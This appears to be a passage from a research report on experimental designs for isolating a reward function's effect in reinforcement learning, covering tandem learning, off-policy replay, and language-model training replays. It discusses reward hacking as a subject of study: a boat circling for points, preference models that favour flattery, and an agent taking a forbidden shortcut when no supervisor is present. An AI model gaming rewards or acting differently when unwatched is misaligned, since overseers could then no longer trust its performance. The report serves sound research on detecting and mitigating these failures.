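Researchers still use the ExORL datasets to test agents that train once and then accept any reward, and the results continue to vary widely between rewards. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the BREEZE method scored 907 for walking and 320 for running with the same exploratory dataset. So if the proxy agent performs well and the intended agent badly, the researcher has to check whether the data are good enough for the intended task, for example by testing whether an agent trained online with the intended reward does much better.

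### Comparing the rewards without training

A researcher could also compare the two reward functions directly, but subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because rewards that look very different can favour exactly the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor for later rewards.

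Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both changes, called EPIC. Its first step removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a *coverage distribution*, which is a collection of transitions that the researcher chooses:

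distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards are equivalent on those transitions and 1 if they are exact opposites.

In the three-action example, an episode is a single choice, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the two rewards. The intended reward is 1 for solving and 0 for exploiting or doing nothing. The proxy reward is 1 for solving, 2 for exploiting and 0 for doing nothing. If the three actions are equally common in the coverage distribution, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. If the distribution contains no exploits, the two reward functions agree on every record and the distance is 0.

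Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in a maze with a reward function called Mirage, which matches the true reward everywhere except near a spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with data from random actions and almost zero with data from an expert, but agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. Mixing the random and expert data raised the distance to 0.397, because some trajectories in the mixed data got round the wall and then strayed from the goal.

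EPIC can also reveal differences that paired runs would miss. In a small grid world, two reward functions had an EPIC distance of 0.27 although the same policy was best for both. They treated a cliff edge differently, but this mattered only if the agent could slip. Two agents trained without slipping could behave identically, and the paired runs would then show no effect of the reward.

On-policy runs may also collect very different data when the distance between their rewards is zero. For example, a shaped reward and the original have a distance of zero, but designers use shaping because it can guide an agent to the goal sooner. Runs with the two rewards may therefore end with different agents if training stops early.

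The distance comes with a bound on *regret*, the reward an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. If K measures how poorly the coverage distribution represents the two best policies, and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the rewards, then:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

With 10 states, 4 actions and an even spread over all transitions, K can be as high as 400. If γ is 0.99 and ‖R‖ is 1, the bound is 640,000 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 100 in total if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.00016.

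In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC's guarantee for covering only the best policies, which real training often fails to reach. They prove that EPIC does not bound the worst-case regret over policies in general, and they propose distances that do. Those distances depend on how the environment behaves, which EPIC deliberately ignores. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC's averaging step evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they can be inaccurate.

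None of these distances accounts for how an agent learns, though the same reward function can be harmless with one agent's data and harmful with another's. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues tested a method that trains a reward function and a policy together. The policy scored −5.4, almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward function scored −27.3. They suggest that the learned reward was reasonable on the transitions the first policy took and failed on the different ones that the new agent tried.

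### When the original failure doesn't come back

Exploratory data are most useful for studying a failure like the circling boat. If the explorer visited both the lagoon and the finish line, an agent trained on the game score would probably circle and one trained to finish would probably race to the finish, and that difference would come from the reward alone.

Other failures may disappear under both rewards. In Suau's corridor with the key, a well-trained PPO agent almost never reached the last square without the key, so its network could learn to ignore the key. An explorer that tried to reach every state would reach the last square both with and without the key, and a network trained on those data would benefit from taking the key into account. The researcher would learn that the failure required narrow data, but not whether the reward had made the data narrow, because the experiment removes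 the reward's influence on data collection.

Exploration also can't produce situations that never occur in the environment. Every CoinRun training level had its coin against the far wall, so an exploring agent couldn't have found one anywhere else. An agent trained on the data from exploration could still learn to go right instead of learning to reach the coin. The guarantee from Jin and colleagues covers only the reward earned in the environment that was explored, so it doesn't rule this out.

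Even a learner that resembles PPO wouldn't recreate the original training. One of the planners that Jin and colleagues analyse, natural policy gradient, belongs to the same family of methods as PPO. During planning, it evaluates its policy in every state of the estimated environment at every update, whereas PPO learns only from the states its current policy visits. A failure that depends on PPO no longer visiting certain states therefore has no reason to appear with natural policy gradient.

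## What happens when one agent learns from another agent's experience?

If an agent explores without a reward, both training runs can use the same data, but that data no longer resembles what the original agent saw as it trained. A different design keeps the original agent's changing stream of data. One agent trains in the ordinary way, and a second learns from the same batches in the same order without choosing any actions. A researcher could then change the rewards for the second agent alone. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind since the 1960s and found a bias in the design that also affects neural networks.

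### Yoked controls

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of kittens so that one kitten's walking moved both of them through the same surroundings. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that did the walking learned to guide its movements properly by sight.

Conditioning researchers used a similar pairing as a control. Cormier (1974) describes a 1961 study by Moore and Gormezano in which people could prevent a puff of air to the eye by blinking in time. Each had a partner who received a puff whenever they did, whether or not the partner blinked. This is called a *yoked control*. The people who could prevent the puffs ended up blinking more reliably, apparently because their blinks had an effect.

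In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church argued that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if control is assigned at random. Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in chickens*, explains how the argument applies to experiments with electric shocks. Suppose that half the animals are sensitive to shock and escape quickly when they can, while the other half escape slowly, and that long shocks harm only the sensitive animals. An animal with control never suffers this harm, because the sensitive ones cut their own shocks short. A yoked animal suffers it whenever it is sensitive and its partner is not, which happens in a quarter of pairs. The yoked group therefore does worse on average, even if control itself makes no difference.

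Church also pointed out that sensitivity changes from moment to moment. An animal with control can end a shock sooner when the shock hurts more, but its yoked partner can't.

Experiments have given mixed support. Cormier tested the argument on eyelid conditioning in 228 rabbits and concluded that the bias gave the animals with control their advantage. Job yoked two newly hatched chickens to each chicken that could end the shocks by jumping onto a perch. In a new task the next day, the yoked chickens failed to escape on 53% of trials, compared with 21% for the chickens that had had control. If the pattern of shocks had caused the failures, two chickens yoked to the same partner should have performed alike, but the correlation between their escape times was only 0.02. That estimate is rough because it comes from nine pairs, and Job did not test Church's point about changes from moment to moment.

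One way to avoid badly matched pairs is to yoke an animal to itself. In *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, eight mice received shocks for pressing one lever, and the researchers then replayed each mouse's own shocks to it while it had access to a second lever. But a mouse may have changed between the recording and the replay. Neural networks seem ideal for this design because researchers can copy a network exactly.

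### Two networks, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) modelled the experiments in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* on Held and Hein's. They called the design *tandem* learning, after the bicycle on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. It extends a similar 2019 set-up by Fujimoto and colleagues.

The active agent used Double DQN, a refinement of the off-policy algorithm DQN. It played an Atari game for 200 million steps and learned from batches drawn from the most recent million. The passive agent had the same kind of network and learning rule, and received the same batches in the same order. It started from different random weights, and it played the game only when the researchers tested it.

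Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that had been enough for the active one. The same happened on simpler control tasks and with R2D2, a larger agent that collects data on many machines at once. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. As with policy churn, some of these differences must have been harmless, but judging by the scores, many were not.

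The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions were less closely related. This matters because one mistaken estimate for a rarely tried action can change the greedy action. Like any offline learner, the passive agent can't correct the mistake by trying the action, and the recorded data mostly contain corrections of the active agent's mistakes, which were different. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training. Cormier's yoked rabbits were in a similar position, since each received the shocks that another rabbit's behaviour had caused.

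Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a *forked* version of the experiment to test whether different starting weights were the whole problem. They trained one agent normally for part of the run and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy continued to learn from the original's games. Although the copy began with a good policy and data from that same policy, its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

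In another version, the copy learned instead from a frozen replay buffer, a fixed set of a million steps that many successive policies had produced. The decline was slower but otherwise similar. So a passive learner can lose a skill it already has, even when it starts with the same weights as the agent that collects the data.

### Why the passive agent fails

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible contributors: the way DQN calculates its targets, gaps in the data, and the way a neural network generalizes.

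DQN trains each value estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate, a practice called *bootstrapping*:

target = r + γ × Q̄(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor, a′ is the action the network currently rates highest in the next state s′, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. Such targets let errors spread from state to state, as in offline learning.

To test this, the researchers calculated the passive agent's targets with the active agent's networks, so both agents trained on the same states, actions and targets. The passive agent stopped overestimating relative to the active one, but it still played much worse in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the failure worse but doesn't cause it.

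A forked experiment without bootstrapping supports this. The copy learned by simple regression to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its prediction error on the recorded data fell as intended, but its predictions for other actions became inaccurate and its play collapsed.

The gaps in the data affect how well the passive agent learns. When Ostrovski and colleagues made the active agent act at random more often, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Having the game randomly repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one made no substantial difference, presumably because it did not lead the active agent to try new actions. A larger replay buffer for the passive agent mostly delayed its failure.

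In a network, training on common actions also shifts the estimates for rare ones, so gaps in the data matter more than they would if the agent stored each value separately in a table. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by letting the passive agent use some of the active agent's layers and train only the rest. The fewer layers it trained, the better it did, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the last one. More updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training was not the problem.

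Ostrovski and colleagues found that the most effective remedy was to let both agents play and mix some of the passive agent's steps into its training batches. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did.

### Agents that learn a model of the world

All these results come from agents that estimate the value of actions. An agent that learns how its environment works might do better on another agent's data, since the environment is the same for every policy. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested this with DreamerV3, which trains a *world model*, a network that predicts the result of each action, and trains its policy on episodes that the world model generates.

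One experiment compared three agents on 31 tasks, including simulated robots and simple games. The active agent collected its own data. The tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order and differed from the active agent only in its starting weights. The third agent could draw on all of the active agent's recorded data as soon as its own training began.

The two agents that collected no data of their own generally did worse than the active agent, especially the tandem agent. In one task, an agent had to move a ball through a maze, and only the active agent succeeded. Chen and colleagues counted how often each place on an agent's final route appeared in the training data. The median was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the agent with the complete recordings and 37 for the tandem agent. The last two had moved into places that the data barely covered.

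Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the policy learns. Training steers the policy towards whatever the world model predicts will give high reward, including places where the prediction is wrong. When the active agent goes to such a place, it records what really happens and the world model improves. The other agents keep training in an imagined world whose errors go uncorrected. In one test, the world model's picture showed the ball near the goal when it was far away.

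A better world model removed only part of the problem. At every step of training, the researchers gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model, so only the policy was its own. The tandem agent then did almost as well as the active agent on a task with a one-legged hopping robot, but still much worse on one with a four-legged robot.

Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of starting weights. They mixed the active agent's starting weights with a different random set, in varying proportions, and trained a tandem agent from each mixture on identical batches. Even a mixture very close to the active agent's weights eventually led to a large difference in performance. They used only one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

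Two changes to the data helped. The first was to have an agent that sought out unfamiliar situations collect it. In most tasks, tandem agents then performed about as well as the collecting agent, but on the hardest tasks, all the agents trained on purely exploratory data did much worse than an ordinary active agent. The second change was to let the agent with the complete recordings add some data of its own. Adding 10% generally brought it up to the active agent's level, but adding 1% sometimes made training less stable, perhaps because the few new episodes did not fit with the rest.

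### A control for learning passively

These results affect how to read any experiment that gives a passive agent a new reward. Suppose researchers record the training of a boat that earns its reward for finishing the race, then train a passive agent on the recording with the game score as its reward. The passive agent finishes far fewer races than the active agent did. It would probably have finished fewer races even with the original reward, so the game score may not explain the whole gap. The fair comparison is with a second passive agent that learns from the same recording and keeps the original reward.

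A complete experiment needs two active agents, one for each reward, and passive agents trained with each reward on each recording. The passive agents' results fill the same four-cell crossed table as in the three-action example, but for a whole training run instead of a single update. The table shows what the results might look like, using invented numbers for the share of test races each agent finishes.

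| Agent | Recording of the run with the intended reward | Recording of the run with the proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Active agent that made the recording | 95% | 0% |
| Passive agent, intended reward | 35% | 5% |
| Passive agent, proxy reward | 20% | 0% |

The passive agent with the proxy reward and the active agent that made the first recording differ by 75 points. Comparing both with the passive agent that has the intended reward shows that 60 of those points come from learning passively and 15 from the reward. On the second recording, the reward makes a difference of 5 points.

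Reading across a row shows the effect of the data. Switching to the recording of the proxy run lowers the score by 30 points with the intended reward and by 20 points with the proxy reward.

The retraining test would compare the two active agents and find a difference of 95 points, but the corresponding difference between passive agents, from 35% to 0%, is only 35 points. The four-cell experiment divides those 35 points between the reward and the data, and it doesn't show that the same proportions hold for the other 60. The larger the gap between active and passive agents with the same reward, the less we can learn about the original runs from the four cells.

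A passive agent can also be too unskilled to misbehave. Circling the lagoon takes good steering and timing, so a passive agent trained on the circling boat's recording with the game score as its reward might crash instead. The researchers should therefore measure circling as well as the share of races finished, and check that this agent circles. If it doesn't, they can conclude little from the absence of circling in the other cells.

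Each cell also needs several runs. A recording depends on the active agent's random seed, and two passive agents with slightly different starting weights can end up far apart after training on the same recording.

Letting the passive agents collect a tenth of their own data would make them more like active agents, but their data would again depend on their rewards, which is the problem the design is meant to solve. Recording a more random active agent keeps the data fixed, but it changes the run that the researchers want to explain, and a boat that often steers at random might never settle into the lagoon. A pessimistic offline algorithm would probably fail less often, but it keeps agents close to the recorded behaviour, which can hide the effect of the reward.

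Another option is to fork the agent and stop training soon afterwards. The copies would have little time to deteriorate, and a researcher could repeat this from many checkpoints. The one-update window is the shortest version. However, short forks can't show what a reward does over a full run, and the forked Atari agents deteriorated quickly.

Ostrovski and colleagues proposed tandem training as a way to study learning methods separately from their effects on the data. The recorded data changes over time as it does in live training, unlike a fixed dataset. In their example, they varied the algorithm and kept the reward fixed. They trained a passive agent with QR-DQN, which learns a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average, on data from a Double DQN agent. The QR-DQN agent did significantly better than the passive Double DQN agent in some games and worse in others.

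### Replaying the training of a language model

Language models make it possible to replay on-policy training almost exactly. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses such a replay to investigate why models that learn from their own fresh answers usually do better than those that learn from a fixed set.

In the online runs, a model with 770 million parameters wrote two answers to each prompt, and a preference model picked the winner. The learning rule, IPO, raised the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, up to a set margin. The offline runs applied IPO to existing pairs of answers. Tang and colleagues chose IPO instead of PPO because it is unclear how to run PPO on a fixed dataset. A much larger model, used in place of human judges, compared each trained model's answers with those of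 a fixed rival.

The online models won more often than the offline ones when both had moved the same distance from the starting model. The online runs had no better information about what people prefer, because their preference model came from the same comparisons that the offline runs used directly.

Tang and colleagues then saved every batch of an online run, with its prompts, answers and labels, and trained a new model from the same starting weights on those batches in their original order. Every update should have been identical, and the training statistics matched to within about 0.1% for most of the run. The researchers attribute the small discrepancy to numerical randomness in the hardware. It grew over time, but the final models performed about equally well.

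Getting such a close match took great care. When one or two batches were missing, or when the same text had been split into different tokens, the learning curves diverged drastically.

Next, they shuffled the saved batches into a random order. The model received the same prompts, answers and labels, but overall did little better than the ordinary offline models. Different coverage can't explain why shuffling hurt, because the two datasets had the same contents. In the original order, each answer arrives when the model is likely to write something similar itself. After shuffling, the model may see answers from a nearly finished model early in its training, and answers from a barely trained one later. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to match the model's current stage exactly.

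Offline training also improved only slightly on the starting model when both answers in each pair came from the strong, finished online model. It did better when at least one answer came from the starting model, which made the data resemble what the learner would write at first.

The offline models picked the winner from the existing pairs more accurately than the online models (60–70% versus about 50%), but they wrote worse answers. Similarly, the Atari agents that learned by regression predicted the recorded rewards well but played badly.

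The loss from shuffling was much smaller on one of the four tasks, which used conversations from Chat Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. With a simpler learning rule that trained only on the winning answer, the shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. The gap between online training and shuffled replay also narrowed on two of three tasks as model size increased 16-fold, up to 11 billion parameters. Today's leading models are far larger, so the order of the data may matter less for them, though the experiment didn't test models of that size.

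### Changing the labels in a replay

In an exact replay, the researcher keeps every prompt and answer in its original order and changes only the labels, for instance by using a corrected preference model to pick the winners. The two runs start from the same weights and train on the same prompts and answers throughout, so they seem perfectly paired.

But the replay matches live training only while the labels agree. If the two preference models disagree on 1% of pairs, about 28% of batches of 32 pairs contain at least one disagreement. On average, the first disagreement appears in about the fourth batch, and Tang and colleagues' runs had 4,000 batches. From then on, the model trained on the new labels has different weights from the model that wrote the answers, so it is a passive learner.

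Suppose the original preference model favoured flattery and the corrected one does not. The recorded answers become more flattering as the original run goes on. A model trained on these answers with corrected labels soon learns to flatter less, but the rest of its training data compares flattering answers that it would no longer write. It gets no feedback on its own plainer answers, so any new fault in them goes uncorrected. In a live run with the corrected labels, the model would have received labels for those plainer answers.

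The replay with the original labels avoids this problem because its data always fit the model, so the comparison puts the changed labels at a disadvantage. The labels still directly cause the difference between the two replays, but part of that difference would also arise after any other change that pulled the model away from the recording.

A researcher can estimate that part by replaying the original labels with a small change unrelated to the reward, such as skipping one or two early batches or starting from slightly different weights. If the resulting model differs from the original about as much as the model trained on the corrected labels does, correcting the labels may have done little more than break the match. If only the corrected labels remove the flattery, the correction caused the improvement.

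The disturbance may not push the model as far from the recording as the new labels do. The researcher can check this by calculating how probable the recorded answers are under each model as the replay continues. If they become much less probable under the model with the corrected labels, the mismatch is still larger for that model, and the comparison is most trustworthy early on, before the two models diverge much.

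## Do off-policy algorithms remove the problem?

Switching both paired runs from PPO to an off-policy algorithm would not by itself make them fair, because each agent normally still collects its own data. Off-policy algorithms are designed to learn from another policy's data, whereas the replayed language model in the previous section ran into trouble learning from answers it would no longer have written. Common choices are DQN and soft actor-critic, which handles continuous actions such as a robot's movements. But "off-policy" only describes which data an algorithm can use, and who collects that data is a separate choice.

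### The agent still fills its own buffer

In off-policy training, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the current policy still collects the data. The loop from earlier in the report changes only in that each batch D_k joins the replay buffer B, and the update learns from the buffer:

B_k = B_(k−1) + D_k

θ_(k+1) = U(θ_k, B_k, R)

The reward still changes the weights, and the weights still determine what the agent records next, so the buffer only delays the divergence. Suppose two agents with the same seed take the same 50,000 random steps before they start learning, and each buffer holds the latest million steps. By step 500,000, the shared steps make up 10% of each buffer, and by step 1,050,000 none are left.

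The data from the two runs can diverge even further than with a softmax policy. In the three-action example, a DQN-style agent could pick the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Once the value estimates are accurate, an agent trained on the proxy reward exploits the flaw in 93% of episodes, and one trained on the intended reward does so in 3%.

In theory, differences in the data each run collects shouldn't matter to an off-policy algorithm. Q-learning, the method behind DQN, estimates the value of an action from its reward and the state that follows, regardless of why the agent took it. If the agent stores every value separately in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, its estimates converge to the correct values whichever policy collected the data. Two long runs would then differ only because of their rewards.

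This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, also argue that DQN and its relatives normally learn from data closely related to their current policy. They tested what happens without this advantage by training DDPG, a similar algorithm for continuous actions, on fixed recordings of the simulated hopper.

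One dataset held all million steps of another DDPG agent's training, with extra noise added to its actions to vary the data. Another held a million steps from a fully trained agent. In both cases, the new agent did much worse than the agent that had generated the data. With the expert's data, it soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value and, like any offline learner, couldn't correct its estimates by trying the actions.

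Collecting its own data therefore helps an off-policy agent learn, but it also makes paired runs diverge. To control the data, researchers have to give both learners the same behaviour policy or the same buffer, which makes learning harder because the data don't match the learner's own policy.

### Reweighting another policy's data

The standard correction for this mismatch is *importance weighting*. It counts a rollout more heavily if the learner would have produced it more often than the behaviour policy did:

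weight = [π(a₀|s₀) / b(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here π is the learner's policy and b is the behaviour policy. The environment's probabilities are the same for both, so they cancel.

The correction requires b to give some probability to every action that π might take (the *support condition*), because it cannot reweight actions that were never recorded.

In the three-action example, suppose the agent with the proxy reward learns from the other agent's second batch. It exploits the flaw with probability 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the other agent, so each exploit gets a weight of about 3.1. Each of the remaining episodes gets a weight of about 0.42. The weighted batch then has the same proportions as one the agent would have collected itself.

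Importance weights change what a paired comparison measures. With exact weights, each learner makes, on average, the update it would have made from its own data, so the difference between the learners includes the reward's influence on the data. Without weights, both learners train on the same records with the same emphasis, and the difference is the reward's direct effect on what they learn from those data. Researchers who want to measure the direct effect should therefore leave the weights out, even though the learners may then learn less well.

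Weighting also breaks down over long episodes. Suppose there are two actions at every step, and the learner takes the first with probability 0.9 while the behaviour policy takes it with probability 0.6. Each step where the behaviour policy took the first action multiplies the weight by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and each step where it took the second multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. After twenty steps with the first action, the weight is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

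The *effective sample size* measures how much information is left. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) gives it as the number of rollouts divided by the average squared weight. In this example, the average squared weight is 0.6 × 1.5² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 1.375 for one step and 1.375²⁰, or about 584, for twenty steps.

| Steps per episode | Weight if every step matches | Effective size of 10,000 episodes |
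|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7,273 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2,035 |
| 10 | 58 | 414 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 17 |

With twenty steps, 10,000 recorded episodes are worth about as much as 17 of the learner's own. A typical episode has 12 matching steps and 8 others, which gives it a weight of about 0.002. All twenty steps match in only about one episode in 27,000, so most batches of 10,000 contain no such episode. When one does appear, it can dominate the update.

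PPO avoids such extreme weights by limiting how far the policy can move. It uses a separate ratio for each action instead of the product over the episode, and raising a ratio past a limit, commonly 1.2, doesn't improve its objective any further. For example, if an action had a probability of 0.6 when the agent collected the batch, PPO gains nothing from raising it above 0.72 on that batch. Because the ratios are separate, PPO doesn't correct for the different states that the new policy would visit. This works if the two policies are close, but not if the data come from an agent that has been training on a different reward for a long time.

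Language models can run into this problem even when the reward stays the same. To save time, developers often let a slightly older copy of the model write answers while the latest version trains. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using answers from a copy up to ten updates old. They capped the importance weights at 8, which had delayed collapse the longest of the limits they tried. The effective sample size still collapsed, and accuracy then dropped sharply.

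Huang and colleagues improved stability by using a better baseline and by lowering the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. The learning rate halves when the effective sample size drops to a quarter of its normal level. With both changes, training remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old. In paired runs, however, two learners with different policies would have different importance weights, so this method would also give them different learning rates.

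### Several rewards, one stream of data

Some systems train several learners with different rewards on the same experience, which is close to what a paired comparison needs. How well they isolate the reward's effect depends on which learner generates most of the data.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) ran many small learners in parallel on a wheeled robot. In one experiment, eight learners each tried to maximise a different sensor reading, such as wheel speed or the signal from the charging station. None of them controlled the robot during training. For 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, the robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random, with a tendency to repeat its last action.

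All eight learners found nearly optimal policies. A single learner that controlled the robot needed about 25,000 steps to do similarly well, so the shared stream took about four times as many steps but trained eight learners. The learners could share a stream partly because the algorithm can learn from short stretches in which the robot happens to act as a given learner would, so whole episodes don't need to match.

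In Horde, the random policy generates all the data, so no learner's data dominate. A learner with the proxy reward and one with the intended reward would receive the same states and actions. But a robot turning on the spot at random soon reaches every angle, whereas a boat steered at random would rarely complete a race. As with reward-free exploration, failures that depend on an agent's own behavior may not appear.

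Letting the learners act makes harder tasks possible. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) introduced Scheduled Auxiliary Control, which trains a robot arm on a main task, such as stacking blocks, and on many simpler ones, such as touching or moving a block. Every recorded step includes a reward for each task. Each task has its own policy, which learns from all the data in a shared buffer. A scheduler selects which policy controls the arm, and did so twice per episode in the simulated experiments.

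One version of the scheduler picks policies at random. Stacking had 13 simpler tasks and one main task, so each policy controlled the arm about 7% of the time. The policies still affected one another's data. Riedmiller and colleagues point out that a policy that has just moved a block leaves the arm near it, which makes it easier for the next policy to discover lifting.

The other version learns which policies lead to the most reward on the main task and chooses them more often. On the hardest test, opening a box and putting two blocks inside, only the learned scheduler succeeded, while the random one learned to put a single block in the box. With a learned scheduler, however, the data come to favour the main reward. If the main reward were the proxy and the intended reward were one of the others, the proxy would again largely determine the data both learners received. The policies also share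 some network layers, so each reward can affect the other policies through the weights even if the data are the same. Paired learners would need separate networks to prevent this.

A more balanced design has just two learners, one for each reward, that take turns acting and both learn from the whole buffer. Even if they contribute equal numbers of episodes, one learner can supply most of the steps. If one boat circles the lagoon for 1,000 steps per episode while the other finishes its race in 250, the circling boat supplies 80% of the buffer. The researchers should therefore balance the number of steps.

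Sharing a buffer can also make both learners worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained groups of ten agents that had the same reward and shared one buffer, so each agent produced only a tenth of its training data. In most of the 55 Atari games, the individual agents did worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues adapted the tandem experiment from the previous section. A mostly passive agent controlled the game in 10% of episodes, and a mostly active one controlled the rest. Both trained on the same batches, but the mostly passive agent did significantly worse, by about as much as the difference between a group member and a single agent. A larger buffer helped on some simulated robots but not consistently in the Atari games. Smaller groups reduced the performance loss.

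Sharing data equally should hurt two learners less than ten, because half of each learner's data is its own. That proportion was enough to close the gap in Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem experiments. But those agents had the same reward, so the data from the other agent was probably more useful than it would be between a boat that circles and a boat that races.

The usual remedies for this loss give the learners different data again. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (2019) has agents learn from one another's experience but mixes in some on-policy data. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with separate reward-seeking and punishment-related components, one of which often dominates data collection and leaves the other with too few useful examples. Its remedy is to sort the records into separate buffers so that each component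 gets data suited to its objective. This helps both components learn, but a comparison between them would no longer hold the data fixed.

Even with a perfectly balanced buffer, the two learners don't recreate the original runs. The agent with the proxy reward now trains on successful races that it would never have recorded alone, and the agent with the intended reward trains on data from the lagoon. The difference between them is the direct effect of the reward when both learn from this mixture of data.

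### Forecasting the effect of a single record

An off-policy learner can also train on its buffer without acting, which makes it possible to compare two futures that differ by one record. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used this comparison to prevent reward hacking. Their method works alongside an ordinary off-policy learner and also trains a reward model, which predicts the reward for each state and action. When the reward in a new record differs noticeably from the prediction, the method checks the record before storing it:

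1. It makes two copies of the agent's current networks.
2. It trains both copies for the same number of updates on the replay buffer, but adds the new record to every batch for one of them.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the current reward model and value estimates, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It keeps the record if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the record and restarts the episode.

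The score for an n-step run is:

score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here r̂ is the reward model's prediction at each step, and Q is the estimated value of what follows. Most experiments used n = 30.

In one test, the agent had to push a box upwards. It first trained in a safe version of the task, then moved to a version where pressing a button gave a reward of 5 but pushed the box down. One copy of the agent, trained on a record of a button press, would keep pressing the button. The frozen reward model had never learned that the button gave a reward, so this copy got the lower score and the method discarded the record. When the researchers moved the button to where pressing it didn't interfere with the task, the method kept every record.

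Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds and on three simulated robots, with ten seeds each. The ordinary learners exploited the faulty rewards. Learners with the check performed the intended task about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The check made training on the robots 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

However, the forecasts weren't always necessary. In another experiment, the researchers froze the reward model after the first phase of training, kept every record and let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This worked about as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a task where an agent could take a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present, but the full method did well there.

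The method needs early data free of reward hacking so that the reward model can learn what normal progress looks like. The check won't help if the reward model already gives high reward to the wrong behavior. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where nothing would lead an agent that has learned to value the points from hitting targets to reject records of circling.

Two failed versions of the method are relevant to designing paired runs. The researchers first trained only one copy, with the new record, and compared it with the current agent. The copy sometimes scored higher because it had trained for longer, so they added a second copy with equal training. They also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. One update barely changed the policy, and by the time the agent's behaviour changed, its value estimates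 and reward model already favoured the hack. Comparing two rewards over a single update has the same weakness.

In the final version, both copies start from the same weights and buffer, receive the same number of updates and use the same random seeds to draw batches. The evaluator, starting states and simulated environment are also the same, so the difference in score comes from the new record.

But the two copies differ in whether they have the record, not in their reward function, so the comparison combines the effect of the state and action with the effect of the reward. To isolate the reward, a researcher could give both copies the same record, with the proxy reward in one and the intended reward in the other. This would measure the direct effect of one label on an agent with that particular buffer. If the agent had already filled the buffer while pursuing the proxy, both forecasts would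 start from data that the proxy had shaped.

The forecasts also usually leave out the data each copy would go on to collect, and one task suggests that this data can matter. In a game about pushing diamonds and rocks into a goal area, the researchers let the copies collect fresh data in the simulated environment during the forecast, so the two copies learned from different data, as two live runs would. The fresh data made hacking easier to detect.

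## What do paired runs show when language models are trained?

Language models do much of their reinforcement learning one answer at a time. The training program takes a prompt, such as a programming problem, from a fixed list. The model writes an answer, the reward function scores it, and the episode ends. Nothing the model writes affects which prompt comes next, so two paired runs can receive the same prompts in the same order throughout, and only their answers diverge. Paired runs of a boat race can't keep receiving the same inputs once the boats steer to different parts of the course.

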